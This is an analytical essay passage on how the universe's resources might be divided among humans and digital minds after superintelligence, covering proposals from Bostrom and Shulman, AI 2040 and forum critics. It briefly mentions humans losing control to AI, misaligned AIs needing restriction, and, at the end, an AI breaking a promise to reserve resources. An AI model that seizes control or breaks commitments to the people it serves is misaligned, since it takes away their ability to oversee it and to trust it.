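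The sun is much more useful in the short run. Dividing its output equally among eight billion people would give each of them over 2,000 times as much power as all of humanity uses now. A fixed share of that size would keep its holder comfortable however much the population grew. If shares were instead recalculated to include new digital minds, each share would fall to the power an average person uses today after the population had doubled about 44 times.

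### One part in ten thousand

In their other proposal, Bostrom and Shulman compare three ways of dividing everything between humans and "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that would benefit from resources far more than people do. Humans could get everything, super-beneficiaries could get everything, or humans could get 0.01 per cent and super-beneficiaries the rest. Someone who wants the greatest total welfare would consider the third option about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. Bostrom and Shulman think that ordinary humans may find it more than 90 per cent as desirable as having everything, because 0.01 per cent of the universe would still make them extremely rich. Both groups would therefore accept a lower chance of either extreme in return for a higher chance of the compromise.

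Bostrom and Shulman's figure of 90 per cent depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value. Suppose each tenfold increase in the power available to a person improves her life by the same amount. Going from what an average person uses today to an equal share of everything takes about 35 such increases. Under the compromise, a human would get all but the last four, which is nearly nine-tenths of the possible gain.

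*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a July 2026 essay on the online forum LessWrong, rejects that assumption. A second mansion adds little to a life, but the essay argues that usable energy also lengthens it, almost in proportion to the amount. Someone with a thousand galaxies would then live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. On this view, the compromise gives humans one ten-thousandth of what they could have had. That is still an enormous amount, and people may value their billionth year less than their fiftieth, but nobody can say how much less.

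Bostrom and Shulman point out that people who want the greatest total welfare do not mind where or when it occurs, so their share could consist mostly of distant galaxies in the far future. This would make a deal easier, since humans could keep nearby resources. This arrangement would not suit digital minds that multiplied quickly, because they would need nearby power long before anyone reached another galaxy.

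The split also requires a way to tell which side a mind belongs to. Bostrom and Shulman believe that an accurate emulation of a person's brain could count as that person's survival. An emulated woman would then stay on the human side, and could copy herself. If the human 0.01 per cent were a common fund divided equally per head, eight billion copies of her would halve everyone else's share. A separate account for each person alive at the start would prevent this, because her copies would have to share her account.

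### What *AI 2040* hands out

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, describe a future in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, AI that is smarter than people in every way, until 2040. They call this scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. An epilogue and a supplement on space governance describe how people might divide the universe. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the team left this material out of the main text because they worried that auctions of galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

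The epilogue to *AI 2040* gives people in general claims to space resources, which they can sell for assets on earth. Commenters on the Alignment Forum call these claims tickets, and one estimates the expected value of each at a ten-billionth of everything reachable, which is 100,000 times Bostrom and Shulman's minimum. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, the epilogue also describes a plan to give 10 per cent of resources to people who have behaved altruistically.

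The same essay describes two safeguards discussed in the supplement. People could be made to wait before selling, which would protect early claimants from selling too soon, though the supplement calls this somewhat paternalistic. Resources could also be distributed in stages, with 10 per cent now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium and so on, which would leave some for people who do not exist yet.

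### Ten per cent at a time

Suppose ten claimants have a pool of 1,000 units and release 100 units in each round. In the first round, each gets 10 units. If the population doubles every 50 years, there are 40 claimants in the second round a century later, and each gets 2.5 units. By the third round, a thousand years after the first, there are more than ten million claimants, and each gets about a hundred-thousandth of a unit. A founder who lived through all three rounds would have about 12.5 units. Later arrivals would get something, but far less than an equal share.

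To give every newcomer 10 units, the fund would have to follow its first release of 100 units with another 100 by the time the population had doubled, 200 more by the next doubling and 400 by the one after that, leaving 200. A reserve of 90 per cent of the pool therefore lasts for only about 3.3 doublings, which is 166 years if the population doubles every 50 years and a little over three months if it doubles every month. A reserve of 99 per cent lasts for about 6.6 doublings but cuts the founders' own shares to 1 unit each.

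A fixed timetable is particularly unsuitable for digital minds. If firms created and deleted them within months, nearly all would exist only between two rounds and never be eligible for anything. The fund could instead release the next tranche whenever the number of claimants doubled, but then anyone who wanted the money early could bring the date forward by copying digital minds.

The intervals between rounds also become extremely long. If each later round comes ten times as many years from now as the one before, the tenth and last 10 per cent becomes available in ten billion years.

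Releasing the pool in stages does give people time to correct mistakes. *Carving Up the Future* compares an early division of the cosmos with the treaty in which Spain and Portugal partitioned the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return. The two countries had no maps and were not sure he had found a new continent, and the people who lived there had no say. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space governance and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. A staged release follows that advice for 90 per cent of the pool. But if the first 10 per cent includes the sun and everything near it, early claimants still get the part that matters most while the population is growing fast.

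### Shares that nobody may sell

*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects most strongly to letting people sell their claims. If people can trade claims for earthly assets, whoever is rich when superintelligence arrives can buy up other people's galaxies and own them permanently. The essay compares this with Russia in the 1990s, where ordinary citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few people gained control within a decade. It proposes banning every kind of transfer, including loans secured on the share and thousand-year leases. Laws already forbid people to sell their organs or sign away their Social Security benefits.

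The Alignment Forum commenter doubts that many people would sell, or could. Buyers would have only the wealth of one planet to spend on nearly everything in the universe. Total assets today are worth about $500 trillion, or roughly $60,000 per person, so that is the most the average ticket could fetch if every owner of anything spent everything on tickets. People in *AI 2040* would not be desperate for cash either. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, each person's dividend from AI rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. (If digital minds qualified for the same dividend, six doublings in their number would cancel out that rise.)

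This makes a repeat of the Russian case less likely, but great inequality would still be possible. If one person in ten sold their ticket and a million buyers split those tickets, each buyer would have about 800 more than someone who had kept only their own. Some of those sales would leave both sides better off. A woman who cares only about the next thousand years has no use for a galaxy she can't reach, and someone who wants to maximise total welfare would gladly pay her for it. The essay accepts that its ban would prevent such trades, and defends it by comparing it to the ban on selling oneself into slavery. That comparison is weakest for resources a person will never live long enough to use.

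An absolute ban on transferring shares also causes trouble when claimants multiply. Under the creator-pays rule, a digital mind that copies itself must provide the copy's share, which it can't do if it may not transfer any of its own. An exception for copies and children would solve this but leave a loophole, because a rich buyer could get a share by paying its holder to adopt them. The rules would also have to specify what happens to a share when its holder dies. Sealaska's life-estate shares cease to exist at that point. If shares instead returned to the pool, newcomers could take them, but hardly any would become vacant if medicine had ended ageing.

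### A thousand light-years at a time

The essay's second proposal is to allocate only the resources within 1,000 light-years for now. Later generations would use "some future competition or civic process" to decide who gets the next 1,000 light-years, and then the 1,000 after that. If some people had to be given larger shares for political reasons, the inequality would apply only to the first region.

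Each region would be larger than the last. If resources were spread evenly, the second and third regions would contain seven and nineteen times as much as the first. The first few increases would be smaller than this because our galaxy is a fairly thin disc. But even light takes a thousand years to cross each region, and a population that doubled every 50 years would grow about a millionfold in that time.

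The proposal also does not promise anyone an equal share. A competition would favour people who had used their stars in the first region to make themselves cleverer, and the essay concedes that later rounds would need some adjustment for this. It treats the adjustment as a solvable design problem, with the advantage that people could fix a bad rule before the next round. That would be possible only if the winners of earlier rounds did not control changes to the rules.

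### Copying before the count

One reader's first thought was that people would exploit the scheme by copying themselves before each round. Suppose a round will distribute 100 units equally among ten claimants, and one of them makes 90 copies of itself the day before. If every copy counts as a claimant, the copier and its copies collect 91 units and the other nine claimants collect 9 between them. If everyone did the same, the claimant with the most hardware to run copies would get the largest share.

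The critic of *AI 2040* answers that all clones of one entity could count as that entity, so copying would gain them nothing. The reader had also mentioned other offspring, raised or designed to share their maker's aims. For these, the critic relies on the universal rights in the epilogue, which might forbid anyone to force such aims on them. Neither answer covers offspring who are not clones and who share the aims without being forced, such as nine children whose parent raises them in a strict faith, or nine slightly different minds that a firm designs to be naturally fond of it.

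If a whole lineage counts as one claimant and every new mind is a copy of a founder, each of the ten founding lineages gets another 10 units in the second round, however many members it has. The reserve is then a fixed share handed out in instalments, and newcomers get nothing from it as individuals. A rule that provides for newcomers has to count some of them separately, and people will then try to produce newcomers of the kind that is counted separately.

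Officials could instead give each claimant credit for the time it has existed since the last round. After a century, the ten original claimants would have a hundred years' credit each, while ninety copies made the day before would have ninety days' credit in total and collect about 0.025 of the 100 units. This would stop a last-minute rush to make copies, but it would do little about a lineage that had been doubling every month for years, because its combined credit would soon exceed everyone else's. Only a quota or other limit on copying, or a bond worth a full share, would deal with that.

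### A privilege for whoever is alive first

Each of these schemes favours people alive at the start, so the main objection to fixed shares, that nobody chooses a date of birth, applies to all of them. How strong the objection is depends on how much the first claimants take. If the first eight billion people take their minimum shares, a later claimant who would have had 100 units gets 99.9992, which gives her little reason to complain. If they take 10 per cent, she gets 90, and if they take everything, she gets nothing.

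A later claimant could still complain about inequality. If the later minds numbered a quadrillion quadrillion, each would have about a quadrillionth as much as one of the first people. Whether that is unfair depends on what she should compare her share with. The first people's minimum is almost harmless if she should compare it with what she would have had without that minimum, but it creates one of the largest inequalities anyone has proposed if she should compare it with what other people have.

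Bostrom and Shulman support their compromise partly on practical grounds. People disagree about what matters and may be mistaken, and they can more easily agree on a division that gives every side most of what it wants. That is a good reason for later claimants to accept a small privilege, particularly if its holders might otherwise have refused to create any digital minds, but it doesn't show that the holders deserve the privilege.

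Bostrom and Shulman also think some early AIs could be owed something for what they went through or contributed. Developers might have to restrict misaligned AIs for public safety, and well-aligned AIs might bring great benefits. In both cases, Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving copies of the AIs so that society can compensate them later, once it is safe. This compensation would be a share reserved for specific claimants, whose number is known when the reserve is made, so population growth would not dilute it.

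Dividing space by wealth is harder to defend. A commenter on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation to avoid contributing to the risk of catastrophe. The company later planned to raise money at $170 billion. If AI shares became claims on galaxies, early investors would own far more of the universe than people who declined to invest out of caution. Expecting such a division may also do harm. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* argues that people who expect holdings to become permanent when superintelligence arrives will take reckless bets and oppose safety measures that delay their returns.

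Equal shares for everyone alive on a set date would remove most of that incentive, since getting richer would not increase anyone's share. But if people knew the date in advance, they would have an incentive to create more claimants before it. A couple who had a baby in time would gain two million stars for the family, and a firm that could get its digital minds counted as claimants would gain far more.

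Later arrivals also need somewhere to live. Participants in the Alignment Forum discussion mention rules against slavery and torture that would bind the owners of distant stars, and one suggests that inhabitants might have a right to leave. Another worries that owners could instruct an AI to keep them faithful to a creed forever. A child born under such an owner could leave only if another owner would accept her, or if part of the universe were still unowned or reserved for people like her. This is a reason to reserve some habitable places, not just a percentage of total resources.

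### Who would honour the claims

A reserve has no residents to defend it, and news of a raid a thousand light-years away would take a thousand years to arrive. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) argues that punishment after the fact can't work at such distances, and develops a suggestion from the *AI 2040* supplement. Every probe sent to another star would carry a superintelligent AI to stop the colonists from seizing resources that belong to others. The AI could also stop them from racing outwards and burning up stars for speed, which might use up part of the reserve before anyone was entitled to it.

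Forethought admits that a flaw shared by all these guards would endanger every colony at once, and that a bad code might last a very long time. It would probably oppose the idea unless there were strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only a few narrow rules. Its proposal lets legitimate authorities update the code, for instance by a vote of everyone. But future claimants have no vote, so a majority of the living could open the reserve early.

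All this assumes that people will still have enforceable property rights. *On Owning Galaxies* ridicules the belief that investors will one day exchange OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies, and blames it on a failure of imagination. AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2040*, expects humans to lose effective control if companies keep racing to build superintelligence. Its plan for dividing space applies if the world avoids that.

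Control by a human could be just as bad for everyone else's claims. One commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* imagines the head of an AI company filling key positions with loyal people, as Stalin did, because being a trillionaire is nothing compared with ruling everything. People could also lose their property legally. A reader of the LessWrong essay argues that beyond a certain point the rich use their wealth to change the laws and take more, so only a fairly equal society can stay equal.

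Fast digital societies might also have more frequent upheavals. If revolutions or confiscations happened once a century at human speed, and society began to run a thousand times faster, a person would face 800 of them in an 80-year life. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security would require extraordinarily stable institutions, and suggest that AIs built to enforce treaties might provide them.

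Reserved shares depend on that stability more than any others, because their owners wait the longest. If a system of property had a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each century, a claim due in 1,000 years would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving until then. A claim due in 10,000 years would have a 37 per cent chance, and one due in 100,000 years about one chance in 23,000.

The doubt about property is therefore a reason to give people some of what they are due early. It also favours small claims. An AI that cared only slightly about humans could give each living person a quadrillionth of the universe and keep more than 99.999 per cent for other purposes. To honour a claim to 10 per cent, it would have to give up 12,500 times as much. A promise to reserve 90 per cent for claimants who do not exist yet would require it to give up the most, and those claimants could not object if the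 AI broke it.
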